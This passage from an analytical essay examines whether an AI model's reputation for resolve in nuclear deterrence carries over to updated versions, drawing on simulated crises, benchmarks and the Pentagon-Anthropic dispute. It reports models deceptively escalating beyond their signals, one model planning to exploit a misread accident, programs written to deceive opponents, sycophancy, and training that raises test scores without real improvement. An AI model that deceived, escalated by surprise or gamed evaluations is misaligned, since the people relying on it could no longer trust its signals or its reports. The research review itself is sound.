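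The second study comes closest to testing an override. In the first, respondents in the automated group read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this statement from the second study because a real system might well include an override, and automation still made the threat more credible. However, they didn't tell respondents that an override existed, so many may still have assumed there wasn't one.

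The machine in the scenario also follows a rule, which is to launch if it detects an attack. A language model would instead weigh intelligence and decide whether to resist, and an update can change how it does so even if its stated task stays the same. Respondents who trust a simple trigger to work may have less confidence in a model's judgement, and they would have more reason to wonder how an update had changed it.

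### Telling people that an AI has changed

No published experiment seems to have tested how an announced update affects the credibility of an AI's threats. Studies of ordinary software come closest, but they measure trust in a system's competence rather than in its resolve.

In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) ran an experiment with 107 people who checked whether a system had correctly found human faces in photographs. They told some participants that the system would use participants' feedback to update itself after each of three rounds. A 45-second pause between rounds made this more believable. The system never changed, and its accuracy stayed at 80%.

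Believing in the updates had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, and participants' belief that the system used their feedback correctly averaged only 4.7 out of 7. Participants rated the system as less accurate in the third round than in the first, regardless of what they had been told. In two further experiments on classifying text, perceived accuracy rose over time, although the system again did not actually improve. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that errors were obvious in the face task but more a matter of opinion in the text task.

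In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied updates that did change an agent's behaviour. In each of five rounds, their 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, corrected its moves, and then received an updated agent. One group saw only a notice of each update. The other groups watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep, after a warning that updates could make the agent worse.

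When an update had made the agent worse overall, participants chose the better agent 42.0% of the time if they compared the agents on the grid they had just corrected, and 72.7% of the time if they saw a grid chosen to show the largest difference between the agents. Solomon and colleagues conclude that people often assumed an update was an improvement unless they saw clear evidence against it.

If foreign officials share this assumption, they might expect a new military model to be more capable, but they could still think it either more or less willing to fight. The experiment has a clearer lesson about continuity. An owner who wants to demonstrate it could show the old and new models acting alike in a familiar crisis, even if they would act differently in others. A rival who doubts it should ask to see the crises in which the two models differ most.

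People may also extend an AI's record beyond its developer or owner to other AIs. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) concludes that people judge all AIs for the actions of one. The study concerns immoral conduct, so its finding may not apply to judgments of resolve. If it does, one country's model could lose credibility because another country's model backed down.

### An experiment on updated models

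Researchers could fill the gap by combining the scenarios from Renshon and colleagues and from Schwartz and Horowitz. Respondents would read that a rival state relies on an AI model to decide how to respond to a challenge, and that the state either stood firm or backed down in its last two crises. Researchers would randomly vary what had happened to the model since those crises: no update, further training, a new version from the same developer, new instructions, or replacement with another supplier's model. Respondents would estimate the chance that the state resists and say whether their own government should challenge it.

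The experiment would mainly measure how much the effect of a record of standing firm shrinks after each kind of update. This would show whom or what people credit with the reputation. For example, an effect that survives a new version but not a new supplier would suggest that people attach the reputation to the developer. A parallel group could read the same story with a human leader who either stayed or left, to test whether people regard a new model as a bigger break than a new president.

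The answers in the 2018 experiments varied by about 20 percentage points around their averages. With that much variation, the study would need about 1,250 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in the effect of the record for any one kind of update, and about 5,000 for a 5-point change. If an update halved the effect, as a new leader with complete control nearly did, 1,250 people would be enough to detect the change clearly.

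A second experiment could vary the owner's power to override the model. Some respondents would read that the leader can cancel the model's decision privately, others that cancelling it would publicly humiliate the leader, and others that nobody can cancel it in time. If credibility depends on what a leader loses by overriding the model, as argued earlier, the private override should remove most of the credibility that automation adds, while the public one should preserve much of it. Researchers should also vary whether intelligence agencies have confirmed which version is running or only the state has said so.

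Calling the model "updated" may change how competent people assume it is, much as a record of standing firm made Country A seem more autocratic. Researchers should therefore ask respondents how capable and how accident-prone the model seems. They should also vary the reason given for the update, because replacing a model that backed down suggests something different from fixing a security flaw.

Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which elites generally responded much as the public did. But the MPs in their own study differed from the public on credibility, so a study of the public alone wouldn't be enough. Researchers can also survey military officers, as Lushenko (2026) did in *AI, trust, and the war room*, which asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about their trust in AI for strategic decisions. The new study would have to ask such officers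 about an adversary's model, since they could trust their own side's AI and still doubt that a rival's would carry out a threat.

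## Simulated crises and games played by language models

Researchers can put language models in charge of invented states, let them threaten each other, and record what they do, whereas survey respondents can only imagine how a machine would act in a crisis. These simulations show whether models do what they said they would and how they use a rival's past behavior in choosing their actions, although the consequences are imaginary.

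### A tournament of nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about. Half of those twelve ended in a decisive win well before the deadline.

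In each turn, a model assessed its opponent's credibility and forecast its next move. It then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at once, and neither saw the other's signal until the next turn. They chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne ranked these options on a scale from −95 to 1000 but showed the models only the descriptions. All-out conventional war is 100 on this scale, a limited nuclear strike is 450, and a threat to destroy major cities is 850.

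Each model also saw an accurate record of its opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns. If the opponent had taken nuclear action far beyond what it had signaled, that betrayal stayed on the record longer, and its weight fell by about 15% per turn.

| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short | Opponent rated its signals highly credible | Opponent rated its resolve highly credible |
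| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 51% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 52% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 21% | 26% |

An action counts as a match if it was within 50 points of the signal. The last column gives the opponent's opinion of whether the model followed through on its stated aims, so it measures reputation rather than resolve. The ratings follow conduct fairly well, and Gemini, whose actions matched its signals least often, was also rated lowest by its opponents.

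Claude's actions matched its signals less often at high stakes than at low stakes, a difference its average obscures. Its action matched its signal 84% of the time when the action was below 200 on the scale. But 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 went further than it had announced, as did 60% of those above 500. Payne describes this as building trust when little is at stake and exploiting it later, and notes that opponents failed to adapt even though they could see the pattern in their records.

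That reading is plausible, but the figures exaggerate how useful the pattern would have been to an opponent. They group Claude's moves by the action it took, and a very aggressive action is more likely than a mild one to exceed the signal before it. An opponent planning its next move needs to know how often a severe action follows a mild signal. Claude exceeded its signals in fewer than one turn in five overall, so an opponent could reasonably have believed them most of the time.

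### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game it played against another model, and won most of its games with a deadline:

| GPT-5.2 | Open-ended games | Deadline games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Average action | 78 | 200 |
| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it reached the level of nuclear use | 17% | 100% |
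| Opponents rated its resolve highly credible | 43% | 67% |

If deadlines made no difference, a gap in wins this large in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The change in how far GPT-5.2 escalated is more convincing than the change in its results. With a deadline, Claude's average action rose only from 187 to 198, and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then acted with restraint. Its opponents believed these signals, and Payne argues that this is why they attacked. A reputation for following through on signals does not deter attacks if the signals are mild.

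The deadline games show how such a record can mislead. In one, which was set to end after 20 turns, GPT-5.2 and Gemini each believed that the other wanted to overthrow its government. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional operation, as it had often done before. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 tended to signal more than it did, and forecast an all-out conventional attack. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes, and the game ended. GPT-5.2 had signalled these strikes, but Gemini could not see the signal in time. If GPT-5.2 deceived Gemini, it did so in the earlier turns, when it did less than it had signalled.

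Claude made similar mistakes. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it expected GPT-5.2 to continue the conventional operations it had announced and chosen in each of the previous five turns. GPT-5.2 launched a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was close to victory with a turn to spare and thought GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. It expected GPT-5.2 to conduct a nuclear test as a demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won.

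GPT-5.2's weights and standing instructions did not change during these games, so inheritance, in the sense used earlier, was perfect. Its record still failed to show opponents how it would behave with one turn left, because the record described its behavior when many turns remained.

In the last crisis of the chain store game, the defender yields. GPT-5.2 instead fought on the last turn, but for a related reason. While turns remained, restraint lowered the risk of nuclear war and left time to recover lost ground. On the last turn, restraint meant certain defeat, and the opponent would have no chance to retaliate if GPT-5.2 fought. Kreps's seller faces the same temptation with a last customer.

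Payne also suggests that the change may have come from OpenAI training the model to avoid harmful or aggressive answers. This training may act as a high threshold that the prospect of defeat can overcome, though Payne adds that nobody outside the company can confirm this. If the change came from sound reasoning about the last turn, any capable successor might behave the same way, but a threshold set by training could change with each new version.

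The deadline may not be the whole cause, because the deadline games used different stories. In one, the models read that survival required decisive nuclear action, and in another that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate them.

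An inspector testing a model on a rival's behalf would face this problem before any crisis began. If the inspector staged hundreds of crises without a deadline, the resulting estimate of GPT-5.2's behavior could be precise for such crises but badly wrong for those in which time is short. The inspector would need to vary the time available, and probably also how far behind the model is.

### Chosen strikes and accidental ones

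Some of the most extreme actions in the tournament were accidents. When a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The simulation disclosed the accident only to the model whose action it had replaced.

GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war (1000), the top of the scale, in two games, both times because an accident escalated the action it had chosen. It had chosen an expanded nuclear campaign (725) in the game over regime survival and a final nuclear warning (950) in a game about fear of a first strike. A few of the paper's footnotes describe strategic nuclear war as GPT-5.2's choice, but the main text and several other notes give the lower levels. Gemini chose strategic nuclear war once, by the fourth turn of a first-strike game. Claude never reached that level and often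 stopped at threatening to destroy cities.

The distinction affects how much one should conclude about GPT-5.2. Choosing 725 or 950 is still a drastic change from its conduct in open-ended games, but unlike Gemini, it never chose an all-out attack. In its stated reasons, it also emphasised military targets and avoiding population centres. A rival that saw only the outcomes would have counted two all-out attacks by GPT-5.2 and concluded that it was willing to choose them.

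Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games and changed 46 of about 658 moves, or 7%. The simulation prompted models to consider telling their opponents that an escalation was unintended, but none ever did. Opponents usually treated accidents as evidence of character. Some models saw an advantage in this. After an accident of its own, Gemini planned to use the impression that it was more reckless than it was.

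A state that uses an AI model could face the same confusion in the other direction. The model might hold back because a message arrived late or a system failed, and a rival might take this as a concession. The state could explain what happened, but its explanation would be suspiciously convenient, as it would be if the state blamed a concession on a defective model.

### Whether mutual credibility speeds up conflict

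Deterrence theory suggests that two sides who believe each other's threats should both be careful. Payne reports the opposite, a "credibility trap" in which high mutual credibility makes each side escalate faster. The evidence comes from the three games that models played against copies of themselves:

| Game | Each side's credibility | First nuclear step | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
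| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The evidence for this claim is weak. The Claude game fits it, but the GPT-5.2 game had equally high credibility and ran to the 40-turn limit without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. The game with low credibility reached the nuclear level first. Three games can't separate the effect of credibility from that of the model playing, and the Claude and GPT-5.2 games also used different scenarios.

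All three games are consistent with the more modest conclusion that the effect of a credible threat or promise depends on its content. Two copies of GPT-5.2 treated each other's restraint as credible and stayed restrained, while two copies of Claude expected aggression from each other and tried to preempt it. Even a threat that is believed stops only a side that would rather back down than fight, as the case of Saddam Hussein in 2003 showed.

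### What the rules rewarded

In Payne's simulation, backing down usually put a player at a disadvantage. After each turn, the side that had taken the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points ended the game. Nuclear attacks destroyed much of both sides' forces, but on the last turn before a deadline those losses no longer mattered, because territory alone decided the winner. The models had to infer these rules from the game, but a player trying only to win had good reason to escalate at the end.

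The rules help explain why threats so rarely worked. The models issued 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent stepped down on the next turn after 27% of them. After a model used nuclear weapons, its opponent stepped down in 4 of 28 cases. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their original positions, which made up about 7% of moves. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that the models may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. They could also have avoided concessions because they understood the rules of the contest.

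Claude had a better record than GPT-5.2 of following through on threats, but this did little for their immediate success. Claude's threats led the opponent to step down 29% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.2, which issued seven times as many threats and often failed to act on them. Claude made only 34 threats, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 46%. Payne argues that the difference in follow-through showed in how opponents described the two models, but not in how they responded the next turn.

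The prompts also assigned each model a character. One state's leader was cautious and worried about his image, while the other was unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. When Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool, it was sometimes describing its assigned character. Payne had each model play both leaders and found that the differences between models remained. So the prompts don't explain why Claude and GPT-5.2 acted differently in the same role, but they may explain much of all three models' belligerence.

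### The same question asked five times

Even without an update, a model may not give the same answer twice. In 2024, Shrivastava and colleagues found that language models changed their decisions in simulated military crises when the prompt was reworded or run a second time. Newer models are still inconsistent in this way.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 151 short scenarios written by international relations experts. Half of the scenarios concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest cover arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons and efforts to prevent it. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They put each prompt to each model five times, with the answer choices in random order, and collected about 380,000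 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. The share of responses that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu AI's GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its responses, and Claude never did.

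| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, others not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% of prompts | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Kreps and Wilson's defender reveals its type by yielding once. If a model's answers vary, a single concession is weaker evidence. Suppose a resolute model resists 90% of the time and a soft one 10%, and a challenger is 90% sure that it faces the resolute kind. The defender's credibility, meaning the chance that it will resist, is then 82%. If the model yields once, the challenger considers the two kinds equally likely, and credibility falls to 50%, the borderline for deterrence. One later act of resistance restores the original belief. Random variation therefore makes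 a reputation easier to recover, but it also lets a challenger win a concession from a resolute model by chance.

An owner can reduce this variation. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that leaves considerable room for chance, and an owner could choose a lower setting. It could also ask the model five times and follow the majority. If a model stands firm in 70% of runs, the majority of five will stand firm about 84% of the time. Two states with the same version could therefore differ noticeably in resolve, and a rival that has tested the model won't know how the owner uses it.

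The rate of nuclear options depended heavily on which country the model advised. Averaged over all eight models, it was about 10% for the United States and 31% for North Korea, a wider gap than the one between the most and least escalatory models. Some of the variation may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. With China as the acting state, a quarter of the responses that Jensen and colleagues examined mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

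This complicates the idea that the reputation could belong to the developer. A rival that watched a model advise one government would learn something about the model, but it could still badly misjudge the advice the same model would give another government. A record of how the model behaved with a particular owner would be more useful to the rival, but it would contain far fewer cases.

In the same benchmark, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models gave significantly different patterns of answers on escalation. Only 10 pairs differed on arms control, 5 on preventing other states from getting nuclear weapons, and none on whether to build them. A state that changed supplier might therefore get different advice in a crisis but similar advice on many other nuclear questions. Models that are similar on one topic can also differ on another. For example, Gemini and GLM both refused arms control agreements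 about 70% of the time, but of the two, only GLM was among the most forceful models in a crisis.

Jensen and colleagues tested one version from each developer, so they didn't measure how much versions of the same family differ. GPT-5.2 took part in both their study and Payne's tournament. It reached the level of nuclear use in 64% of its games in the tournament but recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its benchmark answers on escalation. A whole game gives a model many more chances to use nuclear weapons than a single answer does, and the rules were different too. These differences between the tests, rather than the update, could also explain why Claude Sonnet 4 reached the level of nuclear use in 86% of its games in Payne's tournament while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark.

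Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so comparing them also helps with the unanswered question about deadlines. In the benchmark, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear options 4.2 percentage points more often when told that the state's survival was at risk and that some officials wanted a strategic nuclear strike. Its behavior changed much more in Payne's deadline games, so alarming language alone may not explain that change, although a single multiple-choice question is a poor substitute for a long game that the model is losing.

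### Whether dispositions pass to the next version

The best available comparison of successive versions uses a much simpler game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in tournaments against each other and against simple programs such as tit for tat. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round. Over seven tournaments, the models made almost 32,000 decisions and explained each one.

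Two pairs of tournaments differed in which models took part. The first used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the second used the newer GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often each cooperated:

| Chance of ending after each round | Older OpenAI | Newer OpenAI | Older Gemini | Newer Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 81% | 88% | 63% | 85% |
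| 25% | 80% | 87% | 47% | 77% |

OpenAI's model was more cooperative than Google's in both generations. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe such differences as "strategic fingerprints". But a rival that used the older Gemini to predict the newer one would have been off by 22 points in the first case and about 30 in the second. The older OpenAI model would have been a much better predictor of the newer Gemini, with an error of no more than about 4 points in both cases. It was also a reasonable guide to its own successor, with an error of about 7 points.

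A developer's name therefore predicted its models' conduct well for one company and poorly for the other. This evidence covers only two updates, and each tournament ran once. The models' opponents also changed, because both companies' models were newer in the second pair and successful strategies became more common as a tournament went on. Gemini may have cooperated more partly because it faced more cooperative opponents.

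The closest measure of resolve in these tournaments is how often a model retaliates after being exploited, not how often it cooperates overall. When matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, the newer Gemini cooperated immediately after being exploited only 3% of the time, and the newer OpenAI model 16%. In a later tournament made up mostly of language models, the rates were 9% for Gemini, 47% for the same OpenAI model and 63% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The OpenAI model became about three times as forgiving without any update, apparently because it faced different opponents. Payne and Alloui-Cros don't give these rates for the older models, so it is unclear from their data whether the newer versions retaliate as readily as the older ones did.

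Payne later remarked informally that the newer models in the nuclear tournament showed striking parallels with the personalities in this earlier study. The published figures only partly support this. Gemini was ruthless in both studies, and OpenAI's models were restrained in both when the end of the game was far off.

The two studies differ on which company's model adapted when the end was near. In the earlier study, Gemini did. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, its cooperation rate fell to 2%, while GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time and soon died out. In the nuclear tournament, OpenAI's model changed its behavior completely when time was short, while Gemini's average action hardly changed. Claude had also been the most forgiving of the three in the earlier study, but its successor escalated most persistently in the tournament's open-ended crises.

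Differences between the studies could explain these reversals. One used a random ending and the other a known deadline, and the earlier study included some of the developers' smaller models. Still, anyone who used the 2025 fingerprints to predict how OpenAI's next models would act in a crisis would have wrongly expected them to cooperate until the end. So far, the only evidence that strategic dispositions pass from one version to the next is a rough ordering of two developers in one simple game.

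None of these studies replaces a model in the middle of a game, which would be the most direct test of whether reputation carries over to a successor and would take little extra work. Halfway through one of Payne's crises, the researcher could replace the model playing one side with its successor, tell the opponent in half of the games, and compare the opponent's forecasts before and after the change. If the forecasts stayed the same after an announced change, that would show that the opponent attached the record to the state. If they moved back towards its first-turn forecasts, the opponent would be treating the successor as a new player with no record.

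### Models that write and read programs

Theorists of program equilibrium assume that each player can read the other's program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models do this. They gave models 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, averaging 76 lines, and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then ran the programs to find the right answers.

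The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. It still scored 84% after Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner replaced almost every meaningful name in the code with random characters, so its accuracy didn't depend only on recognising famous strategies by name. Reasoning step by step helped a lot. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40% to 80% when the prompt asked for its reasoning first. All the models did worse on programs that made random choices.

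An accuracy of 88% may not be enough to make a threat credible. Suppose one defender in twenty has submitted a program that always resists, and a reader judges both kinds of program correctly 88% of the time. When the reader calls a program resolute, the probability that it is resolute is only about 28%, because most of the programs given that label are soft ones the reader has misread, so the challenger goes ahead. If two independent readings both called the program resolute, the probability would rise to 74%, though two similar models would probably make many of the same mistakes. The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones very likely read such short programs better.

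In a second experiment, the models wrote the programs themselves. Two copies of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played ten matches of ten rounds each. Before each match, each copy saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, then wrote a new program. During the match, each program could also examine its opponent's source code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated this ten times for each combination of instructions, in both the prisoner's dilemma and a game where players collect coins on a grid.

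This setup resembles a series of frequent updates, because each program's author stays the same while the policy changes before every match. Each side has its opponent's record and the text of the opponent's current policy. The programs examined their opponents' text most in the first match, when there was no record. In later matches they examined it much less and relied mainly on how the opponent had played. The programs' authors continued to respond to each other between matches, and only about 10% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

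When both kinds of evidence were available, the programs relied mostly on past conduct rather than direct inspection, even though the policy had just changed. One reason is probably that ten rounds are enough to learn how a new program behaves, and one betrayal does little harm. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, and many ended up as versions of tit for tat. Another reason is that a short program is much worse than a language model at understanding code. Neither reason would apply to a military crisis, where a single betrayal might be decisive and a state could have its best model read the rival's policy.

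Some of the authors had instructions to deceive the opponent, including through the way they wrote their code, and to hide the deception from anyone who read it. They wrote more programs that tried to exploit the opponent than the others did, and were the only ones to use feints often, but they didn't score much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to simulate how the three kinds of author would spread through a population, purely self-interested authors took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative authors was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. Letting authors read each other's programs did not by itself remove deception. If a state with strong reasons to bluff shows a rival a resolute program, the rival would do better to test it in many simulated crises than to rely on reading the code.

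## How deployed models change and whether outsiders can tell

A rival can't rely on tests of a copy of a model once the owner installs another version, and it may not know when that happens. Commercial developers announce their main releases, but a military can install these on networks that outsiders can't see.

### How long a version lasts

Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, five months later. At that pace, a month-long crisis starting on a random day would have about a one in five chance of including a new release.

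A product's name doesn't identify the model behind it. In its June announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, those two products share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations have to apply for Mythos. A rival that studied Fable 5.2 could therefore misjudge an agency that used Mythos 5.2.

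Anthropic and OpenAI have both let customers keep a fixed version of a model for a while, under a dated name, so that the customers' software doesn't change without warning. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and in November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of all such models for as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights makes it possible to reinstate an old model, but nobody has to keep it in service.

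### The Pentagon's thirty-day target

The American military wants to replace its models quickly. In a January strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon can't work with models that are months or years old. He told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers that the military can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon is to treat suppliers' ability to meet this target as a primary criterion when it buys models. The order requires the military to be able to switch this quickly, but doesn't oblige every unit to switch each time. However, *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), a paper prepared for the Naval Postgraduate School, treats the target as a requirement for the officials who run military programmes.

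Hegseth also wants the military to be "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". That may help in a war, but it's a problem for deterrence, because an enemy that can't keep up with the updates can't form a well-founded belief about how the current version will respond to a challenge.

Other parts of the memo make changing models cheaper and leave less time to examine the change. Hegseth lists testing and certification rules among the "blockers" that slow adoption, and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law. He also wants systems whose parts other companies can replace without the main contractor's help. If this works, changing suppliers will cost the owner less, and a threat that depends on one supplier's model will be easier to abandon. One of the memo's seven flagship projects, Project Grant, is supposed to turn deterrence from "static postures and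 speculation" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", but the memo doesn't explain how.

### Measured changes between versions

A model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51% in three months.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, is closer to resolve because it concerns giving way. OpenAI's models became much more sycophantic and then much less so within four months in 2025. On April 25, the company updated GPT-4o, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI admitted that the update had looked good in its standard tests and in trials with users, and that its release process had no test for sycophancy. When it launched GPT-5 that August,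 it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%.

An update that made an AI adviser more sycophantic would tend to make it confirm whatever its own government already wanted, which is different from making it concede to an enemy. A hawkish leader would become firmer and a hesitant one more hesitant, so the update's effect on a state's resolve would depend on who was in office.

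Behavior can also change without anyone intending it. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's computing systems degraded Claude's answers. One sent requests to wrongly configured servers, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Customers noticed something was wrong, but Anthropic took weeks to find the causes.

These cases measure accuracy, flattery and quality. The best published comparison of strategic conduct is still the one from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often successive versions stand firm in the same set of crises, though an owner could make one in a few days.

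### Whether a developer can pass a disposition on

A developer that trained each version towards the same written standard would give rivals a reason to expect the next version to act like the last. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its models. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling on the company's dispute with the Pentagon, the D.C. Circuit appeals court quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the constitution. He explained that training on "high-level principles and values" gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality".

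A rival can read the documents that set out how a developer's models should behave, but they cover only part of what it needs to know. Developers revise them, and two versions of a model could apply the same broad principles differently to the same blockade. When Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026, it said that the text was for its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Military models are the most likely exceptions.

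Training towards a written standard also has to work in situations that the training didn't include. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). After they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution, and on stories in which AIs behave well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the model's score on that test but didn't improve its results in separate audits.

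The last result matters most for resolve. The obvious way to make a successor resolute is to reward it for standing firm in staged crises. If resolve works like the behavior in these experiments, that successor would pass an inspector's staged crises but might still yield in a real one. Training it on the reasons for standing firm might carry over better to real crises.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found some methods that carry over and one that doesn't. But both accounts are about whether a disposition spreads from one situation to another within a model, not about threats. A developer who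 wants a successor to have the same disposition has to repeat the training on the new model and get the same result.

A successor can also pick up traits from training on its predecessor's output. In *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. After training on those numbers, a second model named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12%. This happened only when both models had the same base model. Developers often use a new base model for a major release, and they can't rely on this method to pass on the old model's traits when they do. A rival should therefore treat a new base model as a bigger change than further training of the old one.

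### Who controls the next version

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic forced two courts to consider what a supplier can change in a model that a military already uses. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, since March 2025. The contract barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions, and on March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

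Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a memo. He pointed to Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", and to an episode in which one of its executives questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. This made him doubt whether the software would keep working. In deterrence terms, he feared that a supplier could make the state's system yield during a crisis. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

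On August 27, federal judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, concluding that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026), she found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to its technology once the government has deployed it in a national security system. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitoring can't change what the model does. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic's head of public sector testified that the company could not push an update without the Pentagon's knowledge and action, according to *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

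On September 25, the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court ruled the other way, two to one, on a separate designation under a different law. The majority held that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing a risk, because Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and those restrictions had stopped tasks for government users more than once. Anthropic had argued that it had no remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber".

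The law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion. She objected that on the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable is a national security risk.

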